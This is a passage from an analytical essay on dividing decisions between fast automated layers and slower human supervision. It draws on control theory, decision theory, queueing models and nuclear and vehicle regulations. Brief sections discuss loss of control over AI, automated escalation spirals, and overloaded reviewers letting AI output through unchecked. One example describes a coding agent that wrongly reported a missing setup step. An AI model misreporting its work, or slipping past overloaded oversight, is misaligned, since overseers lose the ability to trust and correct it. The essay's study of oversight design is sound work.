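Two fast layers follow the trail poorly, and two slow layers fail to correct for the bumps. Identical layers do best at a delay of about 12 steps, where both do a mediocre job. Combining a fast layer with a slow one cuts the error by about 42 percent with the same resources.

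The best mixed design can never do worse than the best identical one, because a designer may also choose identical layers. How much better it does depends heavily on how far ahead a disturbance is known. Nakahira and colleagues plot warnings of up to 20 steps. With 20 steps of warning, the 40-step planner would act 20 steps late and the error would jump to about 21.8, while a 20-step planner would bring it down to 2.05. With no warning, both layers do best at a delay of about four steps, so making them different gains nothing. In this model, a slow and careful layer is worth having only for disturbances that can be foreseen.

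*Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (Sarma, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar pairing in the immune system. Innate immunity responds within minutes to hours but is not very specific. Adaptive immunity takes several days longer and is more targeted. Infections come without warning, but the innate response can hold them back until the adaptive one is ready, much as the containment reserve on an electricity grid limits a disturbance until slower reserves take over.

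### Keeping the layers from interfering

In the steering game, the two layers work in parallel, and Sarma and colleagues note that each can be designed separately. In most machines and organisations, however, the slow layer instructs the fast one. The two then affect each other, and the arrangement stays stable only if the fast layer is sufficiently faster than the slow one.

Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and decision-making, gave the best-known account of why separating fast and slow layers helps. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagines a perfectly insulated building whose rooms have good but imperfect walls. Thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room is almost even after a few hours, but the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is nearly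 even. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to track the remaining changes.

Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable*. Over a short period each part behaves almost independently of the others, and over a long period it depends on them only through an aggregate, such as a room's average temperature. In a table of the links between components, the numbers are large within each part and very small elsewhere. Simon observes that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have this property, although many natural ones do. He finds it in formal organisations, where people deal mainly with a few superiors, subordinates and colleagues. In the economy, he makes an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to most industries.

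Control engineers meet the same issue when one loop commands another, which they call cascade control. Suppose an outer loop keeps a tank at the right level by telling an inner loop how much flow to deliver, and the inner loop moves a valve until the flow matches. Let τ₁ be the inner loop's response time and τ₂ the time over which the outer loop tries to correct the level. In the simplest case the level *y* obeys

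τ₁y″ + y′ + (y − r)/τ₂ = 0,

where *r* is the desired level. Whether the tank overshoots depends only on the ratio τ₂/τ₁. At a ratio of four or more, the level approaches its target without overshooting. At a ratio of one, it overshoots by about 16 percent, because the outer loop keeps asking for more flow before it sees the effect of its last request. If the valve does nothing at all for a while after each instruction, and that dead time exceeds about 1.6 times τ₂, the swings grow until something breaks or overflows.

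Engineers' rules of thumb fall in the same range. Washington University in St. Louis' *Five Rules* recommends that the inner loop be at least five times faster than the outer loop, to keep the loops "from fighting among themselves". *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) also gives a factor of five. APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control* describes a factor of three as acceptable and a factor of two as generally too slow, though two may work in some cases. The 2024 study adds that when one controller coordinates several others, the slowest of them determines its pace.

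*On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) describes the general method. If a fast variable x₂ settles much sooner than a slow variable x₁ changes, engineers can replace the equation of motion for x₂ with f₂(x₁, x₂) = 0, which treats x₂ as already settled at its equilibrium for the current x₁. They then design the system so that the two speeds differ enough for conclusions about the simplified version to hold for the real one.

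Separating the layers' speeds is sufficient for stability but not always necessary. *Sensitivity-conditioning* (2021) keeps a cascade stable on a single timescale by adding a term to the inner loop that predicts its target's movement. This requires knowing how the inner loop's resting point depends on the outer variable, which engineers usually know in a cascade because they designed it. In other settings, a supervisor might get part of the benefit by announcing upcoming changes to its instructions, so the layer below can start adjusting early.

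In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) try to derive the layers rather than assume them. They start from one large problem, finding a controller that achieves a goal without breaking any safety limits. They give each layer its own copy of the variables and relax the requirement that the copies match exactly. This splits the problem into three parts, one for each layer: a slow layer that makes decisions, a planner at moderate speed, and a fast layer that follows the plan.

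One example is a small wheeled robot that has to visit a circle in the middle of a square and then go to the upper right corner. The top layer represents the square as a grid of 196 cells and chooses moves from one cell to the next. The planner turns these moves into a path that the robot can drive, and the fast layer turns the wheels to keep the robot on it. The fast layer passes back to the planner only its tracking error, which is how far the robot is from where it should be.

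One drawback of the split is that the top layer's grid is coarse. In the example, its version of the circle covers less than the real one, so the robot may do more than it needs to. Matni and colleagues find that layers suited to different tasks can together outperform any one of them alone. According to *Thinking Fast and Slow* (2017), designers typically assume that the timescales are separate, solve each layer's problem on its own, and have no guarantee about how the solutions will work together.

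### Where the theory stops

The steering formula adds the errors of the two layers, which is reasonable if bumps affect only the reflexes. Nakahira and colleagues warn that it may fail when bumps also disturb the rider's sight. If shaking halves the planner's information, from 4 bits a step to 2, the total error in the worked example rises from 1.78 to 2.05. If the shaking instead makes the planner respond 5 steps too late, the error rises to 6.78.

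In an emergency, the failure that sets off an organisation's automatic response may also cut the communications that managers rely on, or occupy the people who would otherwise be planning. The fast and slow layers may also depend on the same faulty data, so a review by the slower layer gives little protection. Designers have to look for such shared causes before relying on the slower layer, and the formula does not help find them.

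The formula also puts no limit on how hard the controller can push. In the worked example, a bend and a bump can together move the rider by 1.1 in one step. If the rider's muscles can correct at most 1 per step, the worst error grows by 0.1 every step without limit, however good the reflexes and planning are. Engineers call such an actuator saturated. When layers share an actuator, a planner that uses nearly all of its range leaves little for the reflexes. Lecture slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, therefore make it part of the supervisory layer's job to keep the layer below from reaching its limits. For the strategic layer, this means deciding in advance how much capacity to hold back. Grid batteries pose the same problem when they run flat.

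Nakahira and colleagues also mention *waterbed effects*. When a controller suppresses errors at some frequencies, errors at others can rise, as pressing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part bulge. A fast layer tuned to resist one type of shock may amplify another.

Timescale separation depends on the fast layer settling, so that the layer above can ignore the details. But some fast actions have small effects that add up instead of settling, such as wear on a machine or a shift in what customers expect. If a trading program makes a million trades, each wrong by a dollar, the net error is typically about a thousand dollars when the errors go in random directions, but a million when they all go in the same direction. Nobody checking single trades would notice the difference. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* reports a small simulation in which individually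 permitted actions drifted past the alarm level unless a slower monitor fed its findings back to the layer below.

Simon's single thermometer works because the average temperature is the only thing about a room that matters to the other rooms. The slow layer has to measure the quantity that is drifting, so someone has to know which quantity that is. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that non-linear causes don't fit near-decomposability well. In chaotic systems, simple low-level processes can produce very different results at a higher level, so an average may hide the detail that decides the outcome.

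Matni and colleagues assume that the designer knows exactly how the system behaves when they derive their three layers, and they describe a systematic treatment of uncertainty as an open problem. A robot on a flat floor comes close to meeting that assumption, but a language model acting as an agent is much further from it.

The cases so far have one designer and one goal, and the theory's hardest case is one in which rivals own the fast layers. Suppose two automated systems respond to each other, each with 1.2 times the force of the other's last move. Either owner might consider that a moderate rule. After 60 replies, or one minute at one reply per second, the latest move is more than 50,000 times as strong as the first. The exchange dies out only if the product of the two multipliers is below one, and neither owner controls both. An owner who lowers one multiplier enough to guarantee this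 may have to accept losing the exchange.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes this problem in cyber defence and in war. When attack, response and counter-response are all automatic, defenders may have less time to understand an incident before its effects spread. The military escalation it describes resembles Marwala's spiral between two countries' forecasting systems, and market crashes are another example. Each system's slower layer oversees only half of the loop, so a remedy has to bind both sides, for example with an automatic pause that stops both systems at once.

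### Slow supervision and loss of control

In control theory, a well-designed upper layer is supposed to be slower than the one below. The tank in the earlier example overflows when the outer loop is too quick. This is a reason to doubt, as a general rule, the common argument that institutions must be losing control of AI because it changes faster than they can respond.

Sienicki and Sienicki reach a similar conclusion by another route. They define *control lag* as when consequential changes to deployed systems come more often than anyone can assess them and respond. They argue that lag does not prove safeguards are failing, or that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control is widening. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, and an organisation can postpone deployment until it has a response ready. The size of the changes matters as well as their frequency. There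 is also no common scale for subtracting control from capability. Even with one, a widening gap might still leave enough protection, and a constant gap might already be unsafe.

Whether a slow review is enough depends on how far the system can move before someone corrects it. Suppose a process can drift 100 units before it causes harm, and people review it every 30 days. At 2 units a day, it will have drifted 60 units by the review, so the review is frequent enough. At 5 units a day, it will have drifted 150 and already caused harm. The review interval is the same in both cases, so a regulator also needs estimates of the drift rate and the margin to judge whether the process is under control. Both are often hard to measure.

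Lag is more serious than this suggests when the fast layer's rules keep changing. The theory lets the fast layer act at any speed, provided its rules stay much the same while the slow layer considers them. If a developer replaces a model every month and an assessment takes three months, each assessment describes a system that is no longer running. Sienicki and Sienicki consider repeated lag worrying when developers deploy consequential changes before anyone can assess or constrain them. Either the usual ratio then has to apply to updates, with the developer releasing them more slowly than assessors can examine them, much as Marwala proposes for models that retrain themselves, or the operating envelope has to be tight enough to contain whichever version is running.

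### From steering to institutions

The way industrial plants are controlled suggests that the comparison with institutions is reasonable. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) reviews the standard methods for building a plant's control system from layers and simple parts. Slides from NTNU, where Skogestad works, extend the factory hierarchy to people, with a process engineer above the operators and a manager at the top, and base the structure on timescale separation. According to the slides, software for optimising the whole plant in real time is rare and manual control remains common. Although no theorem requires people in the upper layers, plants may therefore keep them there partly because those layers are difficult to automate.

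Simon thought his theory might be relevant to social systems, but that "application would be too strong a term". He also repeated the general belief that executives higher up in an organisation plan further ahead, though he gave no measurements like those Jaques collected.

Some of this reasoning also applies to institutions, because it depends on timing and hardly at all on nerves or valves. A regulator that needs a year to decide carefully can deal with a risk it sees two years ahead. For a risk it sees only a month ahead, it needs something prepared in advance, such as an operating envelope and a safe default. The advice against changing instructions too quickly also holds. If a ministry revises a rule every month and companies need six months to adapt, its statistics describe companies in transition, and it can't tell whether any version of the rule worked. It also makes sense for a bank,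 like a refinery, to check whether its fast layer has reached its limits and whether that layer's small errors all lean the same way.

These numbers do not carry over to committees. The factor of five comes from loops that engineers can measure and retune. The 1.78 depends on values chosen for an example and on the relation R = λT, which holds because of how fibres fit into a nerve. A committee with twice as much time may learn twice as much, or it may spend the extra months waiting for an absent member. Without some idea of how much extra time improves a committee's accuracy, nobody can calculate its best delay as one can for a reflex.

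In the steering model, both layers also try to reduce the same measure of error. In an organisation, however, the people who run the fast layer may earn more when it strays. A trading desk that receives a share of the profits has a reason to push against the risk committee's limits, and it often knows more than the committee about how to get around them. The desk also has an interest in under-reporting its tracking error, so the institution needs to get that figure from someone else, such as an auditor whom the desk does not pay.

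## Decision theory: which choices to hand over and which to send up

Control theory explains how a slow layer can guide a fast one, but it assumes the decisions have already been divided between them. Decision theory gives a way to divide them by comparing the average loss from mistakes and delays under each arrangement.

### The basic test

Suppose a machine makes the wrong decision with probability eₘ and a person with probability eₕ. A wrong decision costs L, and the wait for the person lasts W minutes at a cost of c per minute. An organisation should delegate the decision to the machine when

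eₘ·L < eₕ·L + c·W.

Dividing by L gives eₘ − eₕ < c·W/L. The machine can have a higher error rate than the person and still be the better choice, as long as the difference is less than the loss from waiting divided by the loss from a mistake. The larger the loss from a mistake, the smaller the difference in error rates that a given delay can justify.

Suppose a bank's monitoring software suspects that a server is leaking customer records. The software is wrong in 10 percent of such cases and a security analyst in 2 percent, and each mistake costs $20,000. Each minute without a decision costs $500, and the analyst needs 20 minutes to respond. Letting the software decide costs an average of $2,000 in mistakes. Waiting for the analyst costs an average of $400 in mistakes plus $10,000 in delay, so the software should decide, even though it is wrong five times as often. If the analyst could respond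 in under 3.2 minutes, the analyst should decide, because the delay would cost less than the $1,600 saved by making fewer mistakes.

A single error rate can hide that some mistakes are much worse than others. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, therefore count missed failures and false alarms separately and also consider how often failures happen. Suppose a missed failure costs $1 million and a false alarm $1,000. The machine misses 1 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of normal cases. The person misses 10 percent and raises a false alarm in 1 percent. If one case in 1,000 is a real failure, the machine is the better choice, costing about $60 per case compared with $110 for the person. If only one in 10,000 is, the person is better with the same error rates, costing about $20 compared with $51 for the machine.

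### Reversibility and the value of waiting

Suppose the bank's software is set to delete an old archive that it has classified as redundant. The software is wrong 2 percent of the time, and a records manager is wrong 1 percent of the time. Losing a needed archive costs $500,000, and waiting a day for the manager costs $50. Letting the software decide therefore costs $10,000 on average, while sending the decision to the manager costs $5,050, so the manager should decide.

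If the bank keeps a copy for 30 days, restoring a wrongly deleted archive costs perhaps $1,000. The software then costs $20 per decision and the manager $60, so the software should decide. The backup changes who should decide without improving anyone's judgement. But it helps only if someone notices the mistake before the copy is deleted. If one mistake in ten is noticed later than that, the average mistake costs $50,900, and the manager is again the better choice, at $559 per decision against $1,018 for the software. This is why Jaques's measure, the time a mistake takes to show, matters as much as the time available to act.

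Irreversible decisions also prevent people from using what they learn later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict a development even when nobody dislikes risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with two periods. A landowner can develop a tract now or wait, and learns at the start of the second period what preserving it is worth. Only waiting lets the landowner use that information, because developing now settles the tract's use for both periods.

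The archive works the same way. Deleting it saves $10,000 this year and $10,000 next year. There is a one in four chance that a court case next year will make the archive worth $60,000, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. Keeping it for both years is worth $15,000 on average, so a simple comparison favours deletion, at $20,000. But the bank can keep it for a year and then decide. That gives a one in four chance of $60,000 and a three in four chance of saving $10,000, or $22,500 on average, which beats deleting now. Fisher's *option value* is the gain from choosing after the information arrives instead of fixing next year's choice today:

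E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete]) = 22,500 − 15,000 = 7,500.

E is the average over what might happen. The gain can't be negative, because picking the best action in each case does at least as well as picking one action for all cases.

The gain from waiting depends on what people can learn. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if it brings no information. It also reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But waiting can have irreversible effects too. The OECD's example is climate change, where postponing action avoids spending money that nobody can recover but allows warming that nobody can reverse. Similarly, the bank cannot recall stolen records.

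Option value is a reason to delay a decision, but not in itself a reason to ask a person. Software instructed to keep every archive for a year would capture the same $7,500. A person adds value only by learning something during the delay or by judging what they learn better than the software would.

A rule that uses the word "irreversible" also needs to define it. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, uses a more practical measure. It gives each action a *reversibility window*, the time within which someone can undo the action before the harm starts to compound.

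### When the question is when to act

Sometimes everyone agrees on an action but disagrees about when to take it. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) analyses a boss who has the authority to decide and a subordinate who knows the best moment but prefers a somewhat earlier or later one. Both know about this bias, and the boss cannot remove it with payments. Whether the boss should delegate depends on the direction of the bias, because neither can go back and act earlier.

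A plant manager may want a failing plant to close later than it should. He recommends closure on the date he prefers. His boss then realises that the best date has passed, but she follows his advice because closing at once is the best choice left. Since she will follow it, he has no reason to distort it. She can also set a final date after which she closes the plant whatever he advises. Delegating the decision to him is never better for her than keeping it, and usually worse.

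A product manager who wants to launch too early creates the opposite problem. When he recommends a launch, his boss infers that the best date is still to come and waits. He expects this and recommends launching even sooner, which makes his advice much less informative. If his bias is small enough, she does better by letting him decide. She does better still by keeping control until a certain point and then handing it over.

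The paper's simplest example lets us check these claims. The best date is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 2, the bias is 1/8, and the boss's loss is the square of the timing error. The averages are as follows.

| Subordinate's bias | Boss decides on advice | Subordinate decides | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too late | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.013 (boss steps in at 1⅞) |
| Too early | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.013 (boss hands over at 1⅛) |

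The result suggests that a hasty agent doesn't necessarily need the tightest control, contrary to common intuition. For example, it may be worth letting a coding agent that tends to release software a little too soon choose the release date, once a minimum testing period has passed. This conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that the agent's bias is small and known, that the agent knows more than the person does, and that the release is worth making eventually. A developer seldom knows an AI agent's bias that precisely, but can retrain the agent, which the theoretical model doesn't allow for.

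The late case applies to shutting systems down, because a team that profits from an automated system will usually want to stop it later than the organisation should. The organisation should therefore keep that decision and ask the team for information. Grenadier and colleagues also find that a subordinate recommends action sooner if the boss might discover the truth independently, so an audit can shorten the delay even when it finds nothing.

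### Escalation as a queue

The basic test treats the wait W as a fixed number, but it depends on how many other cases need the same person. Suppose a reviewer can clear μ = 20 cases an hour and receives λ = 18. A new case waits for the N cases ahead of it, which take 1/μ hours each on average, and then for its own review. Its total time is T = (N + 1)/μ. In a steady queue, the number of cases present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, so N = λT. Substituting this into the first equation gives

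T = 1/(μ − λ).

At 18 cases an hour, each case takes half an hour on average, including the three-minute review. At 19, it takes an hour, although the reviewer still has 5 percent of the day free. At 20, the backlog grows without limit.

The formula describes a long-run average for one reviewer. It assumes that cases arrive at random and independently, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the waiting alone:

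ρ/(1 − ρ) · (1 + s²)/2 · m.

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, m is the average review time, and s² is the variance of review times divided by m². The exponential case has s² = 1. If every review took exactly three minutes, s² would be zero and the wait would fall from 27 minutes to 13.5.

AI assistance can lengthen the wait even when it speeds up the average review. Suppose AI summaries cut the average review by a tenth, to 2.7 minutes, but a few misleading ones cause long corrections and raise s² to 4. The wait rises to about 29 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a busy reviewer will rationally let more AI output through unchecked, because each check delays everything behind it.

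The assumption that cases arrive independently is the one most likely to fail in an emergency, when one event sends many cases to people at once, as happened with robotaxis in San Francisco. The average then gives almost no guidance.

Even in normal conditions, each case adds to the wait for other cases. The number of cases present is λ/(μ − λ), so at 18 cases an hour each extra case adds about five hours of waiting in total, half an hour for itself and four and a half hours for others. An agent that counts only its own wait will therefore ask too often. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who can answer at most one question per period. An agent can search for missing information itself or ask, and its best policy depends on two thresholds for the number of failed searches. Letting an agent withdraw a question it no longer needs answered can also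 help.

The safe default has to hold while a case waits, and some cases take much longer than the average. If the average is 30 minutes, one case in twenty takes more than 90. *SARC* requires denial by default if nobody answers within the reversibility window. In its example, an agent needs approval for any purchase order of €50,000 or more, and the order fails after 10 minutes without an answer. In the simple queue above, 72 percent of cases would still be open at that point. To answer 95 percent of cases within 10 minutes, the reviewer could take only about two an hour and would be idle for nine-tenths of the day. Two reviewers who take 36 cases an hour from a single queue would cut the average wait from 27 minutes to about 13.

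Denial also does harm. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (Orban, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary environmental agency that used to check 200 permit applications a year at about 40 hours each. AI lets consultants submit 2,000 that look equally good, which would take 80,000 hours to check instead of 8,000. Approving them unchecked is too risky, so the agency stops deciding, and development stalls even though nobody chose to stop it.

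The default can also be an action. Under the rule in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the bank could have the software disconnect the leaking server immediately, because that is easy to undo, and let the analyst decide whether to reconnect it.

### When an AI agent should ask

The test becomes simpler if the person is always right. Acting then costs the chance of error multiplied by the cost of an error, and asking costs the person's time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule that an agent should escalate when its chance of being right falls below

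1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error).

If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75 percent.

One study tested eight language models on decisions that people had already made, such as loan approvals and the moderation of Wikipedia comments. Each model received the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for the case at hand, then either acted or escalated. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from about 53 percent to above 100 percent, so the most cautious models would usually escalate even when certain to be right. Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated themselves in 201 of 304 comparisons.

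Telling a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that errors cost four times as much raised its share of correct choices only from 62 to 64 percent. Also letting it reason at length raised the share to 79 percent. Training it to calculate the expected cost raised the share to nearly 100 percent, including on a type of decision absent from its training. Without the accuracy figure, the share fell to about 84 percent. The arithmetic of escalation is easy to teach, but estimating the chance of being wrong is harder.

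People are fallible too, and the work already done matters. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can pass its task to a more reliable senior. The junior should escalate when its confidence falls below

q − γ/L + (remaining steps × κ)/L,

where q is the senior's reliability, γ the cost of escalating, L the loss from an error and κ the cost of each further step by the junior. Suppose q is 95 percent, escalating costs a tenth of L, and a step costs a hundredth. With ten steps left the threshold is 95 percent, and at the end it is 85. An agent should therefore ask more readily at the start, when asking can still save work.

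These thresholds assume that the reviewer judges equally well however many cases arrive. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models congestion but acknowledges that it leaves out fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes fatigue. In its model, each extra request makes the reviewer slightly more likely to approve without thinking, so safety starts to fall before the agent escalates everything. This result comes from a model applied to scored agent actions, not from measurements of real reviewers, so it shows only how too much escalation could reduce safety.

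Escalation need not transfer the whole task either. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a file from the wrong place and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. A supervisor who saw the first mistake could take over, check later claims more carefully or let the agent continue. Careful checking takes less effort than taking over, and would probably have caught the second mistake.

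### Speed against the rival criteria

Recent designs for AI agents seldom use speed to decide what a person should see. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) sends a decision to a person when confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a budget. *Think Before You Act* (2026) does so when a rule forbids the action, nobody can undo it, or the agent is unsure whether it has permission. Speed determines whether a person can take part before the action takes effect, but not whether that person's judgement is worth having.

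High stakes are not always a reason to involve a person. If the harm from an error and the harm from delay both double, the test gives the same answer, as it may in missile defence. If only the harm from an error rises, c·W/L shrinks towards zero and the decision should go to whoever makes fewer mistakes, whether person or machine. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) reaches a similar result when it compares an agent with a chat assistant. The extra reliability the agent needs to make up for any extra time or trouble it causes shrinks as failures become more harmful.

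Comparing expected losses also works badly for forbidden acts. *SARC* considers a risky action that usually brings a gain G but breaks a rule with probability ε, at a penalty of M. The action still has a positive expected value whenever ε is below G/(G + M). With a gain of $100 and a penalty of $1 million, the test accepts a one in 20,000 chance of breaking the rule. A larger penalty lowers the threshold but never to zero. If the rule protects something that nobody may trade away, designers have to block the action before anyone applies the test.

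The need for a value judgement is the criterion that differs most from speed. Later evidence could reveal a technical mistake to everyone, but people who agree on all the facts of a value-laden decision can still disagree about which outcome is worse, and therefore about L.

| | Technical | Value-laden |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A battery responds to falling grid frequency. The machine acts alone. | Relays cut off some districts within seconds to save the rest of the grid. The machine acts, in an order that people chose beforehand. |
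| **Slow** | A rail company plans next year's track repairs. The machine can decide if it makes fewer mistakes, and people check the results. | A country decides how much risk of blackouts to accept in return for lower bills. People decide, and machines estimate the consequences. |

A rule based on speed alone works well for the battery and the blackout risk, but it would keep people planning track repairs that software might plan better. It correctly leaves the relays to the machine, but it overlooks the need for a public decision on the order of disconnection, so an engineer could settle by default whether a hospital or a factory loses power first. Many decisions also mix the two kinds, as repair planning would if it involved choosing between busy city lines and villages with no other transport.

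Vague instructions make it hard to tell which questions better predictions could answer. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, object to rules such as "complex cases go to a human" because they leave complexity undefined. They want the rule to specify what the person must find out, for example whether an upset customer wants sympathy or a refund. That is a question of fact, and a better model may learn to answer it. But better predictions won't settle how generous the company should be to customers who complain.

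### What follows as models improve

When a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person, eₘ − eₕ is negative and the test favours the machine even if delay does no harm. Suppose a company's directors choose badly in 20 percent of major investments and a machine in 15 percent. The test favours the machine even though taking a month to decide would do almost no harm. Anyone who relied on the test alone would therefore hand over slow decisions as well as fast ones. The slow pace of strategic decisions is a reason to leave them to people only while people make them at least nearly as well as machines do.

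One reply is that a person with the machine's advice may do better than the machine alone. Drexler argues that slow decisions leave time for this. The comparison then depends on whether people improve the machine's choices or make them worse, which only experiments can show.

Error rates are also much harder to measure for slow decisions. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 15 percent error rate from a 20 percent one takes about 900 decisions by each side. A payment filter can make that many in a minute. A company that makes ten major investments a year would need 90 years, and both the market and the model would change in that time. Fast decisions are better candidates for delegation partly because they happen often and their results come back quickly, so people can check whether their trust was justified.

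Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes increasing a machine's authority gradually as such evidence accumulates. The final decision is a weighted average of the machine's recommendation and that of an established process, with the machine's weight between 0 and 1. If the machine recommends investing $100 million, the established process recommends $40 million and the machine's weight is 0.25, the organisation invests $55 million. The weight depends mainly on outside validation and only a little on the machine's own confidence. In simulations, this adaptive policy did best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the quality stayed poor, a simpler rule that moved straight back towards the established process did better. The method suits amounts of money but not all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to close a hospital ward's only operating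 theatre.

Even a machine that predicted every consequence correctly would need a definition of loss. Someone has to choose L and c before running the test, and when a decision depends heavily on values, that choice largely determines the result. A machine could infer the numbers from people's past decisions, but it would repeat old priorities that people might want to change. Apart from legitimacy, this is the strongest reason to keep the strategic layer with people, and it applies equally to the priorities that a fast machine has to act on within seconds.

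## Rules that already draw the line in seconds and minutes

People rarely know the error rates and harms they would need to compare expected losses. Regulators in several industries have had to set limits anyway, in seconds or minutes. These limits show where officials drew the line when lives or large sums of money depended on it. They are weaker evidence that the numbers are right, because some rest on little analysis.

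### Reactors: thirty minutes without people

When a pipe breaks in a nuclear plant, the reactor can lose cooling water faster than its operators can work out what has happened. Automatic systems therefore shut the reactor down and pump in water. The fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so cooling must continue, and regulators must decide how long the automatic systems should work without operator action.

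The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, expects plants to have automatic protection, with no human help, against any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, according to its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). The 30 minutes begin when control room staff learn that the plant needs a safety system. WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, counts from the fault itself, which is usually about the same moment.

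ONR bases the figure on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they face many alarms at once and don't yet understand the situation. It admits that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, since the answer would differ with each event and plant.

Suppose an alarm sounds, and analysis shows that the operators will understand the fault 18 minutes later. The plant's owner still can't rely on them to act before minute 30. If opening a valve takes 12 minutes, the plant must be able to stay safe without operator action until minute 42. If understanding the fault takes 40 minutes, work starts then and the plant must be able to stay safe until minute 52. A plant that can stay safe for only 35 minutes fails in both cases, so its designers have to automate the valve or fit a bigger water tank. The regulator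 makes designers change the plant until people have time to think, whereas engineers on the electricity grid fit the response to the time that physics allows.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is less definite. Its guide on safety analysis advises designers not to rely on any operator action until a cautiously chosen time has passed. It gives 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant as examples, but designers must justify the figure for their own reactor. Some countries wait much longer before relying on portable equipment, for example 8 hours if it is on the site and 72 hours if it is elsewhere.

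ONR accepts that, during the half-hour, operators may start a safety system before the automation does, or restore one that has failed. But the design should prevent them from switching off or weakening a system that is working properly while the signal that triggered it persists. During that time the automatic action takes precedence over the operators' decisions, much as an aircraft's collision warning takes precedence over an air traffic controller's instructions.

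The 30-minute rule also has exceptions. An owner may be able to claim a faster response from a crane driver who is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane. For severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed to withstand, ONR asks for realistic estimates instead of the 30-minute assumption, and treats claims of early human action with considerable caution. Owners of existing plants that don't comply have to show why automation is not reasonably practicable. The safety systems keep running after 30 minutes, and the only change is that the owner's safety case may start to rely on people.

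The United States considered a similar rule for more than 20 years without adopting one. In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identified the need for a time limit to help decide which actions plants had to automate. According to *Item B-17*, NRC staff assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 uses, and that trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. On those assumptions, automatic controls would be 100 times less likely to fail than operators in the early period and 10 times less likely afterwards.

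But the staff also assumed that operators took only a tenth of the short-term actions, so a new rule would have removed little risk for its estimated cost of $72 million. They acknowledged that a more detailed analysis could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. In 2000 the NRC closed the question without adding a requirement, concluding that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

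The NRC had come close to endorsing an industry standard instead, the American Nuclear Society's ANSI/ANS-58.8. The 1984 edition set simple timing requirements. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, designers were to use them early on to decide whether operators or automatic systems should start a safety system. The 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, also set minimum response times. The NRC's staff proposed endorsing it, but an expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), objected in 1995. According to the panel's later letter, *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), it objected because nobody had made the standard's technical basis available for review.

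The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time needed for manual actions. The emphasis seems to have moved from a general number to evidence about each plant.

The NRC was already demanding such evidence in the 1990s. In *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), it warned plant owners against replacing automatic actions with manual ones without proper justification. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, a 1996 procedure assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes after a small pipe break to switch the emergency cooling to recirculated water. The owner lacked adequate evidence that they could do this in time if a particular valve failed to close, because the plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure. The owner had also ignored credible operator mistakes that would slow the switch.

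### Cars: ten seconds, then stop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres an hour. Drivers may use them only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. While the system drives, the driver may use the car's screen for other things.

When the system can no longer continue, it issues a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take over. The system keeps driving, switches off any entertainment on the screen, and must make its warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which may begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights, slows down and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. The driver can take control at any point. Once the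 car has stopped, it stays there until someone drives it away.

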